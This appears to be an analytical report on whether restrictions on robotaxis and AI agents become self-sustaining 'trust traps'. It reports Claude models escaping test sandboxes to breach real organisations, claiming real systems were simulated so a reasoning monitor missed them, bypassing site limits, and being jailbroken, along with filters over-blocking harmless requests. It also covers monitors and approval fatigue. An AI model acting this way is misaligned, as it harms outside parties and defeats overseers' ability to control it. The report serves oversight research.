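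Federal crash data remain poor. Since 2021, companies have had to report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, but not how many miles they drive. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) could therefore calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily. Its researchers also had to remove hundreds of duplicate records and decide case by case which crashes a human driver would have reported. IIHS president David Harkey said the system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

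Jang also found that Waymo and Cruise recorded driverless operation differently, so an obvious way of selecting driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 returns 455 Waymo incidents and only one from another company. The companies write their own crash descriptions, and Jang found that in at least 20 of 112 crashes in which an airbag deployed, the description did not mention it, although another field on the form did.

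A 2025 rule change brought the threshold for reporting property damage closer to the one for human drivers, which makes comparisons easier. But regulators now hear about fewer minor collisions, some of which might have warned them of a fault.

### Why Cruise's end was not a trust trap

Cruise's robotaxis never returned to service, but not because the restrictions made it impossible to gather evidence about them. Cruise had already resumed testing when its owner, GM, stopped funding the robotaxis, citing commercial reasons. The DMV had not yet restored Cruise's driverless permits. Owners sometimes abandon this technology without a suspension, as Ford and Volkswagen did when they closed their self-driving company, Argo AI, in 2022.

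The suspension probably still contributed to GM's exit. It delayed Cruise's revenue and gave Waymo a longer lead, and KQED's *After Losing Billions, GM Ends Effort to Develop Cruise Robotaxis* presents the exit as a result of the crash. But the suspension was a trust trap only if Cruise's cars could safely have done more, which nobody has shown. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable Cruise crashes between 2021 and 2024 but had no mileage data, so it couldn't calculate a crash rate.

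### When the money runs out first

A restriction can become permanent even when overseers are slowly gathering the evidence they need to lift it. Suppose oversight quality is now 40 out of 100, and a regulator will restore a company's permit once it reaches 80. If each month of supervised testing closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 90, the regulator would restore the permit after 16 months. A company that spends $80 million a month needs $1.28 billion to last that long. If it has only $1 billion, it runs out of money and closes during the thirteenth month, when oversight quality is about 76.

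Four more months under the same restriction would have been enough here, so this is not a trust trap, in which more time would not help. An outside researcher could easily mistake it for one, because companies with more than $1.28 billion recover, those with less disappear, and a one-off loan of $280 million would have a lasting effect.

An owner with plenty of money may also stop early. Regardless of what it has already spent, it should continue only if the expected value of returning exceeds the remaining cost. Suppose finishing the work will cost $1.5 billion and a successful service would be worth $5 billion. Continuing makes sense if the chance of success is above 30 percent. If a rival's growth cuts the value to $2 billion, the chance has to be above 75 percent. An open-ended suspension makes continuing harder to justify because the owner also has to budget for a delay of unknown length,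 which might cost a company of Cruise's size perhaps $1 billion a year.

When a company gives up on robotaxis, it loses much of its progress. GM kept some of Cruise's expertise by moving some employees to its driver-assistance work, according to IoT World Today's *GM Stops Funding Cruise Self-Driving Taxis*. But a new owner reviving the robotaxis years later would need to rebuild the team and test new software, and much of the old evidence would no longer apply.

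The public loses less when another company offers the same service. People in San Francisco can still take a driverless taxi because the suspension applied only to Cruise. If a restricted AI system has no close substitute, its developer's closure could end a useful service, even though the regulator never decided to end it.

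## Restrictions on frontier AI models in 2026

In the summer of 2026, two restrictions on frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, mostly ended within weeks, whereas Cruise spent more than a year trying to get its robotaxis back into service. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, imposed one restriction on itself by pausing some of its testing and training. The US Department of Commerce imposed the other by barring foreigners from using two Claude models, which led Anthropic to withdraw them for everyone.

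### Anthropic's pause of its own tests

Before Anthropic releases a model, it tests how well the model can carry out cyberattacks. In a typical test, the model has to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve a piece of hidden data. The model runs without the filters that block requests for cyberattacks in released products, because the testers want to know what it can do. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) calls such tests a critical step in developing models, because the company uses the results to design safeguards.

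In several of these tests, Claude models reached the live internet and broke into the computer systems of real organisations.

The pause that followed was unusual because the restricted activity was itself used for oversight. A developer that suspends its cybersecurity tests loses some useful work, as a retailer does when it suspends its refund agent, but it also knows less about what its next model can do. It must then either delay the release or choose safeguards with less evidence.

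| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
| 23 July | Anthropic begins searching 141,006 of its own test runs for similar cases and stops all cybersecurity tests |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three incidents |
| 4 August | The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 in its own tests |
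| 31 August | Anthropic reports that its cybersecurity tests and most of the paused training are running again |
| 9 September | Anthropic discloses a fourth incident and a much wider search |
| 9 October | Anthropic reports further, milder cases of unintended actions |

Before the pause, Anthropic had relied largely on one safeguard, setting up each test environment correctly. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the main addition is a classifier, an automated system that checks for a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its high-risk internal cybersecurity tests to better-isolated machines. When it ran automated monitors over recent internal tests, it found several configuration mistakes that models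 had made use of, but none had led to a breach of an outside system.

Anthropic also paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks. It kept the higher-risk training environments off for several weeks while engineers built a similar classifier, modified so that training would not encourage models to evade it. Most of this training had resumed by 31 August, but some high-risk environments still needed human review, and others needed an updated classifier. OpenAI had committed to a two-week pause in its own reinforcement learning, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*.

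A trust trap can form only if oversight stays the same or gets worse during a restriction. Here the company used the pause to improve oversight. Anthropic had done something similar in April, when it froze changes to its training environments for about a month. New environments had been arriving faster than its systems could vet them, so oversight was getting worse while work continued. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or tasks a model could cheat on, and reinstated them only once they were fixed.

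Anthropic found that, despite better detection, human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

### What a longer search found

Anthropic's first search missed some transcripts of tests with internet access, including one that contained the fourth incident, from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. According to its September assessment, Anthropic first flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 percent, that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and then had Claude review them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

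This is reassuring, but four known cases are a weak test of a search. A method that missed a third of such incidents would still find all four about 20 percent of the time. Anthropic also knew what the four incidents looked like when it designed the wider search.

The company became less confident in its models after more weeks of investigation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, and said that its newest model had stopped on its own when it realised its target was real. By September it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue. When researchers reran the newest model from points in the same transcript, it continued the attack in most reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

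If Anthropic had ended its investigation in July, it would have trusted this model too much. The hot stove effect predicts the opposite error, in which an overseer trusts a system too little because a restriction hides favorable evidence about it. That error requires the overseer to stop looking for evidence, but Anthropic had many old transcripts to study while the tests were off.

It also tested its new tools on the incidents. The live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. A second set, which read a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the incident involving Mythos 5 because the model repeatedly asserted that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated this as true.

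### Do tests without internet access measure less?

Under the rules Anthropic published on 31 August, cybersecurity tests run without internet access by default. If a test of a pre-release model needs a connection, the company and the outside evaluator must first determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of bounds.

In October, Anthropic apparently went further and cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) reports that the cut applies until Anthropic can guarantee control of its agents. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or got around a restriction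 to reach data behind a fee. Anthropic judged that these cases did minimal harm and were much less severe than the summer's breaches.

AISI has also stopped providing internet access as standard in its cybersecurity tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In nine of the institute's 43 runs, Mythos 5 had gone beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

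The loss is probably small for tests of what a model can do. Most of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests were already meant to run offline, and testers can measure a model's ability to break into a server by having it attack a copy. Still, Anthropic acknowledges that internet access adds realism, and has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh that realism against the risk.

Tests of how a model chooses to behave may lose more from being run offline. Anthropic had seen no sign of misconduct this severe in its checks before release, and learned of it only because some tests had a live connection by mistake. In one simulation of the incidents that the company built afterwards, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30 percent. Offline tests can therefore reveal a problem once someone has thought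 to test for it, but a live connection is more useful for finding problems that nobody has thought of.

The 30 percent figure is also hard to interpret. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. They might behave better on the real internet, or they might wrongly conclude that it is simulated too, as Mythos 5 did. Researchers could learn more by randomly assigning each run of the same tasks to a live connection or an accurate offline copy, but the live runs would carry the risk that the restriction is meant to prevent.

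Of Anthropic's 2026 restrictions, the one on live internet testing most resembles a trust trap. The restriction could sustain itself if the company needs proof of control before it reconnects its tests and can get some of that proof only from connected tests.

Engineers can still get other evidence from replays of past incidents, which show whether the monitors catch them, and from customers' daily use of released Claude models on the web. Those models run with safeguards, so their record is weaker evidence about a model tested without them. If the October restriction was still in force in early December, it had lasted about two months, which is too short to tell a trap from ordinary caution.

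### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The second restriction came from outside the company. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners for defending computer systems.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump issues an executive order on advanced AI, which states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models |
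| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars all foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic disables them for everyone |
| 26 June | The department lets approved US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials cited national security but gave no details of their concern. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

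The government has not published the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* gives the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the order's most likely legal basis. Under that law, the Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs a licence to export something. The department has often used this power over computer chip sales to China, but never so broadly.

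Amazon researchers triggered the restrictions by reporting a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. They had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, the administration held that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised its concerns.

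Anthropic thought the order was disproportionate. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested, including two from OpenAI and one from China, could write the same demonstration. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to stop anyone from using this technique. But the comparison covers only what the Amazon researchers found. A working jailbreak can also be a sign that worse ones exist, and Anthropic expects someone to eventually find one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. The test results therefore do not show whether a short pause to investigate was reasonable.

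### What changed before the models returned

During the 18 days of controls, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the change. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong".

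Mythos 5 was the first model to return. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that appropriate safeguards were in place and that listed organisations could use the model without a licence. The list contained more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

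It is less clear what Anthropic had to promise. Lutnick's letter mentions a commitment to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases but, as Axios notes, gives no details. When the controls ended, Anthropic published its own list of commitments. It would give officials early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials could test both before release. It would also tell the government about serious jailbreaks, assign staff and computing power to joint research, and help develop a voluntary industry standard. Anthropic presented some of this as a continuation of earlier work, so the list does not show which commitments, if any, the department had demanded.

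The model came back somewhat more restricted. The new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding, and the service passes any blocked request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Bove describes the return as a reset to the situation before the order, which is true of who could use the models. DeepLearning.AI, an education company whose founder sits on Amazon's board, reports in *Fable's Return and Fallout* that users complained about restrictions on coding and on basic biology questions. Some users also objected to new limits on how much they could use Fable 5 without paying extra, but those limits were commercial terms.

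Such a filter can make a model less useful by blocking harmless requests. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 out of a million coding requests use the forbidden technique, and the filter blocks 99 of them. If it also raises the false-alarm rate from 1 to 1.5 percent, it blocks about 5,000 more harmless requests, or roughly 50 for each forbidden one it blocks. That may be worthwhile if the forbidden requests are dangerous, but according to Anthropic, the technique in the Amazon report gave access only to routine defensive work.

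An overly strict filter could persist if nobody saw what it blocked, but that seems unlikely here because Anthropic keeps customers' Fable data for 30 days, partly to study jailbreaks. Its staff should be able to sample blocked requests and estimate how many were harmless. The company has promised to reduce the false alarms.

### Did politics drive the order?

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration. In February the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Just Security says it was unclear why the Commerce Department had singled out Anthropic's models, and that some people suspected this dispute was the reason. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, points to a broader record of retaliation against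 the president's opponents. But the left-leaning think tank also concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

Some evidence suggests that more than politics was involved. The complaint began with Amazon, one of Anthropic's business partners. OpenAI, which had no comparable quarrel with the government, had to limit its release two weeks later. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily. If those requests came before the order, officials at least tried a milder step first.

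A government could lift controls quickly because a company had fixed a real problem or because the two had struck a deal. Outsiders can't tell which happened without seeing the order and the reasoning behind it.

Whether a restriction serves as a bargaining tool matters for diagnosing a trust trap. If it does, the restriction could remain or be lifted regardless of the company's safety evidence.

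### From one order to a system for new releases

OpenAI launched its next model, GPT-5.6, on the day Mythos 5 partly returned. At the government's request, the company offered the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. On 8 July, 12 days later, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. According to Axios, OpenAI told reporters that such reviews were not sustainable.

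In early August the administration reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" for the most capable models but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress argues that the framework is voluntary only in name, because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. Lutnick's description of the Fable 5 review fits this reading. In a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. Because the framework is unpublished, outsiders cannot easily tell which later releases have gone through it, or on what terms.

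An order against one developer thus became a check on several. This could make a trust trap less likely, because government testers who examine each new model before its release keep their skills and get fresh evidence. It could also make one more likely if developers don't know what standard the testers apply, because they then have less reason to invest in meeting it, like the developer in the earlier example that expected no audit. DeepLearning.AI's *Fable's Return and Fallout* similarly calls for a predictable process with known standards.

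### Judging both cases by the tests for a trap

Most of the evidence these two cases provide about the mechanism counts against a trap, because the overseers could still learn what they needed to under both restrictions. Anthropic had its transcripts and could build monitors while its tests were paused. After the June order, the public lost access to Fable 5, but Anthropic and the government could still test it. Two cases cannot show whether similar systems settle at different levels, where a threshold lies or whether small disturbances fade.

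The order could have weakened oversight by barring Anthropic's foreign employees from the models, since some of them presumably worked on safeguards. AISI, which had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, presumably lost access too. If those bans had lasted for a year, the people best able to find the model's flaws would have had little practice with it. The department let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again after two weeks.

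The quick return of access is the strongest evidence against a trap, since a trapped system would have stayed restricted. Both systems may have been below a threshold and regained access only because Anthropic made an effort large enough to count as a big push. This cannot be ruled out, because nobody knows what a smaller effort would have achieved. But it could be true only if the restrictions would otherwise have sustained themselves, and neither lasted long enough for skills to fade or evidence to go out of date.

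Anthropic's record from July to October looks more like a case of recurring incidents, as Waymo's freeway record did. The October problems were milder and of a different kind, so they don't show that the summer's fixes failed.

### Why leading developers may be the least likely to be trapped

A company with a very valuable product has a strong reason to pay for the evidence needed to lift a restriction on it. If that takes $10 million of testing and engineering, a product that earns $50 million a week recovers the money by returning to sale a day and a half sooner, but one that earns $50,000 a week would have to return almost four years sooner. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in May and was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it stood to lose more than a few weeks' sales in a long dispute.

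Anthropic also had staff it could reassign. In the month before Fable 5's launch, it had moved people from other teams to double the number working on its safeguards. Separately, that spring it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their normal work.

Other organisations also wanted the models back. Axios reports that the withdrawal had weakened the cyber defences of US allies. Keeping the restriction therefore created problems for officials that a regulator rarely faces when a small company loses permission to run a single product.

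Large developers can also gather more evidence. Anthropic could search hundreds of millions of transcripts, compare Fable 5 with several of its own older models, and rerun an incident many times from different points. A firm that has built one agent on someone else's model may have a few thousand records and no access to the model's inner workings.

The same advantages create the opposite risk, because a company that finds each week of restriction expensive has a reason to declare the problem solved too early. In the summer, Anthropic itself decided when to pause and resume its tests, and it resumed them before it had finished investigating why its models had misbehaved. It had put new monitors in place by then, and it later signed an agreement with METR, an independent evaluation organisation, to investigate the incidents. Even so, a quick return is only weak evidence that a developer's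 system was safe, though it is good evidence that the developer was not in a trust trap.

These cases are weak evidence of how common trust traps are elsewhere, because news outlets follow the largest developers closely, and those developers have the most money, staff and influence to end a restriction. A trap is more likely at an ordinary company that switches off an agent after one bad week and earns too little from it to pay for the tests that could bring it back.

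## How companies and users supervise AI agents

Most AI agents work inside ordinary companies, and outsiders rarely learn when an agent loses a permission or whether the company restores it, so a trust trap would be hardest to see there. The available evidence comes from news reports, surveys and the logs of companies that sell agents.

### Banks and their own agents

In *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls*, Reuters reported on 23 November 2026 that several large and mid-sized US banks were putting stricter limits on the AI agents they had built themselves, in response to the summer's incidents at technology firms. The report relies on unnamed sources.

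Four sources told Reuters that banks were limiting what their agents can reach, for example by separating them from critical systems, and were getting better at spotting and stopping harmful activity. Two said banks were also cutting back agents' credentials, the passwords and keys that let software into other systems. One added that banks were limiting how long agents can keep working and making backup plans in case they have to shut an agent down.

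Banks were already blocking other companies' agents from customer accounts, but some apparently still got through. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in October that unvetted agents were reaching US bank accounts and that JPMorgan, Bank of America and others were rushing to contain the risk.

Some restrictions on AI agents stop people from using them, which also cuts off evidence about whether they are safe. Others limit the harm an agent could do, which can make it reasonable to use the agent more.

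| Limit | Effect on use | Evidence the bank still gets |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking outside agents from customer accounts | Stops it | Little, apart from blocked attempts |
| Limiting running time | Stops long tasks | Records of short tasks |
| Separating agents from critical systems | Stops work on those systems, and makes other work less risky | Records of the other work |
| Better detection and backup plans | Stops nothing, and makes wider use less risky | Records of all permitted work |

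Narrowing an agent's credentials can make room for more unsupervised work or simply add another restriction. Suppose a bank has a person approve each payment because an agent with access to every payment system could lose it $20 million overnight. If the bank limits the agent's credentials to 100 invoices a day of up to $500 each, the agent can lose at most $50,000 a day. The bank might then let it pay those invoices without approval, and would collect a record of unsupervised work. If the bank narrows the credentials but still requires every approval, it limits the loss but learns no more than before. Reuters does not report which of these the banks have done.

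Four months after the summer's best-known incident, one unnamed source said it had a "chilling effect" on banks' adoption of the latest models. This could be the first step towards a trust trap, because a bank that doesn't adopt a model gets no experience of its own with it. But one person's description doesn't show how many banks held back, for how long, or whether they were wrong to.

### Why approving every action can weaken oversight

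After an incident, a cautious company may try to preserve both safety and evidence by letting an agent keep working but requiring a person to approve each action. However, an agent can produce more requests than anyone can judge, and people start to approve them without looking, which is known as approval fatigue. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability when they responded to a US government consultation. Microsoft argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human reviewer.

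The largest measurement comes from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the research firm that ran the study replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

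Fatigue explains only part of the failure, since more than four-fifths of testers approved the command even early in a session. They also had less to lose in a test environment than they would have had in their own files. Anthropic doesn't say whether the firm chose at random when to make the swap. If it didn't, the testers who had already seen 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

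In everyday use, people approve 97 percent of the permission requests from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because if only one request in 100 deserves a refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 percent. Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents, which is better evidence that they review its work, although they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because it is dangerous.

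A survey with no vendor behind it found similar results. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. Sixty-four percent often did so for at least one type. The share was only slightly lower among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code (61 percent) than among the rest (67 percent). An agent can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code it delivers, so careful code review doesn't make up for approving actions without checking them.

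Many requests are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request was unclear about what the command would do to the files. A request to run a set-up script, for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. Even careful reviewers may disagree. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers judged whether 125 agent actions were risky, and their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

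Reading the records afterwards is not much easier. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Anyone checking their work would have had to read 7,230 words.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* uses a model to show that sending more actions to a tired reviewer can make an agent less safe. In a made-up example, an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, ten of them harmful. A reviewer who has to approve all 1,000 catches one of the harmful ones. Suppose software instead picks out the 50 riskiest actions, including seven of the harmful ones, and the reviewer has time to catch 80 percent of those seven, or between five and six a day. The reviewer now checks only 5 percent of the agent's actions but catches 56 percent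 of the harmful ones, up from 10 percent.

A restriction can therefore weaken oversight by giving the overseer too much to review, as well as by cutting off evidence. A manager who sees harmful actions get through despite human approval may conclude that the agent needs even tighter control. That conclusion could sustain a trust trap if better-chosen checks would have made wider use safe.

But the approvals also have to stay in force, and users often switch them off. Anthropic reports that 25 percent of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and that 62 percent of users had at some point bypassed the checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Individual users overloaded with approval requests therefore seem more likely to remove the restriction than to keep it. A trap is more plausible where an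 administrator controls the settings, because the overloaded users can't change them.

### Replacing approvals with an automated check

In August 2026 Anthropic began making an automated check the default in Claude Code. A classifier reviews each risky action and blocks those that look destructive or go beyond what the user asked for. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands from the tester study, or 89 percent. The testers caught only six that it missed. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. This limit allows more use, though the longer runs are evidence that it is convenient rather than that it is safe.

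The evidence from real work is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automated check contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. Users choose the mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

In an earlier test, the classifier missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* concedes that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

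The software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that constant approvals don't keep people safe, but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety results. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm, which is close to what the banks are doing. Many developers seem to agree. Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy. In more than half the responses, developers asked for agents that work within set bounds, show what they are doing, or take actions that can be undone.

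### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used logs from late 2025 and early 2026 to study how people's supervision of Claude Code changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question, or the user interrupts it.

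Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the work, stepping in when something goes wrong. If so, they give the agent more permission but still supervise it in a different way. But experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction, and many interruptions have little to do with safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or a correction, which accounted for 32 percent of interruptions. In another 17 percent, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

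The logs also can't show whether the same people changed their habits, because the figures compare newer users with those who stayed long enough to become experienced. Imagine that 1,000 people start, of whom 200 always approve automatically and 800 never do. If 80 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second keep using the tool, 160 of the 400 who remain approve automatically, so the share doubles from 20 to 40 percent without anyone changing their habits. The logs also stop covering people who give up an agent after a bad experience, the group that a study of trust traps would most need to follow.

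Anthropic sees signs that users give its models less autonomy than the models can handle, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1 percent of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that existing models could already have worked for longer.

Such a gap is not yet evidence of a trust trap. Anthropic compares its figures with METR's estimate that the model Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time at tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. A system that fails half the time may be capable of long work without being safe to leave unsupervised. The autonomy agents are allowed also nearly doubled in a few months, so it isn't stuck.

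These findings come from one company's users, most of them writing software. People can run code to see whether it works, but Anthropic notes that trust may develop more slowly in law, medicine or finance, where checking an answer can take as much expertise as producing it. The company has limited information about agents that its customers build. It estimates that 73 percent of those agents' actions involve a human in some way, but its method sometimes detects human involvement where there is none.

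### When trust grows without evidence

The opposite danger is that people relax their supervision out of habit. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and skipping review when they were short of time. Repeated approval may reflect fatigue or deadlines rather than growing trust. If someone approves 200 file deletions without reading them, a tool that learns from past approvals may start letting the agent delete files without approval, even though nobody has learned anything about the agent.

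Knowing about failures doesn't seem to stop developers from approving agents' actions without close review. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70 percent of developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents often did so for at least one type of action, compared with 43 percent of those who had not. The gap remained after adjusting for how often and how long they had used agents. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to review requests less closely, and were no more likely to use other safeguards. Developers working on safety-critical systems reported more unreviewed approvals than others for six of the seven types of action.

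This is the reverse of the hot stove effect, though hearing about an incident is different from experiencing one. The survey also relies on volunteers describing their own behaviour at one point in time, so it can't show whether anyone became more careful after an incident.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how the same drift could affect a whole organisation. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In this one, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. Six outside reviewers spent three months looking for weaknesses in the argument.

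One path to harm that Barrett and colleagues identified requires no bad intent by the AI. Teams first use a model for low-risk work such as testing code. It does well, so they give it more important tasks and check it less. Eventually it writes most of the new software, and the staff no longer understand their own systems well enough to notice a fault. Barrett and colleagues consider this highly plausible without strong countermeasures, because similar drift has occurred even in industries with decades of safety experience. They did not measure such drift at Google DeepMind.

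Trust of this kind is partly earned, since it starts from a record of good work. But the record covers easier tasks than the ones the model takes on later, and it may come from checks that were too shallow. Passi and Singh saw an example in a computational biology laboratory that was testing AI agents. One agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. Its answer fell within the accepted range, and the researchers at first counted the task as a success. When they examined its method, they found that it had measured only one fly, which happened to move at close to the group's average speed.

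Passi and Singh also point out that a more reliable agent can be harder to oversee, because people become complacent and failures are harder to notice. A long run of approved actions is therefore poor evidence for lifting a restriction. Suppose an agent requests 10,000 actions, 20 of them dangerous, and its reviewers are as inattentive as the testers in Anthropic's study. They would refuse about three of the dangerous actions and approve the other 17. If they approved everything else, the approval rate would be 99.97 percent. A company that lifted the restriction on that basis might believe it had escaped a trust trap when its reviewers were not checking carefully.

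### The missing panel

Researchers would need a dataset that follows the same deployments over several years to find out how often restrictions on ordinary agents become traps. No such dataset appears to be public. Another Anthropic analysis covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, but only between October 2025 and April 2026, with fewer than two sessions per person on average. It can describe how people used the agent in those months, but not what happened to agents after a restriction.

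Companies that supply models can't easily fill the gap. If the retailer in the earlier example shut down its refund agent, its supplier would see the same fall in traffic as if the retailer had moved to a competitor. The retailer would know the reason but might not have kept the evidence. Only 20 percent of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

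A useful panel would enrol deployments when they begin, before any incident, and keep following those that a company later restricts, replaces or abandons. For each one, it would record:

- what the agent may do without approval, with the date of and reason for every change
- the model, tools and tasks, and when they change
- how much of the agent's work people check, and what tests they run
- how well overseers catch harmful actions, how often they raise false alarms, and how long they take
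- what the company spends on oversight, and what the agent is worth to it

The last item would help to separate a trap from a loss of commercial interest, which was the difficulty with Cruise.

Oversight quality would be the hardest to measure, because approval rates are a poor measure of it. Researchers could plant harmless fake errors, as in the tester study, and count how many the overseers catch. If overseers caught half of 100 planted errors, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points either way, compared with about 31 points if they caught half of ten. A test that small would also create false recoveries, because deployments that scored badly through bad luck would tend to score better the next time. But planting too many errors would add to the overload the researchers are trying to study.

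The panel would have to be large. Suppose 10 percent of deployments lose a permission after an incident each year, and 5 percent of those restrictions become traps. A panel of 1,000 deployments would produce about 100 new restrictions a year, five of them traps. After three years it would have about 15 traps, probably too few to locate a threshold, while a panel of 10,000 would have about 150. Researchers would also need to follow each restriction long enough to tell a trap from slow convergence, so the study would have to continue for years after the last restriction entered the panel.

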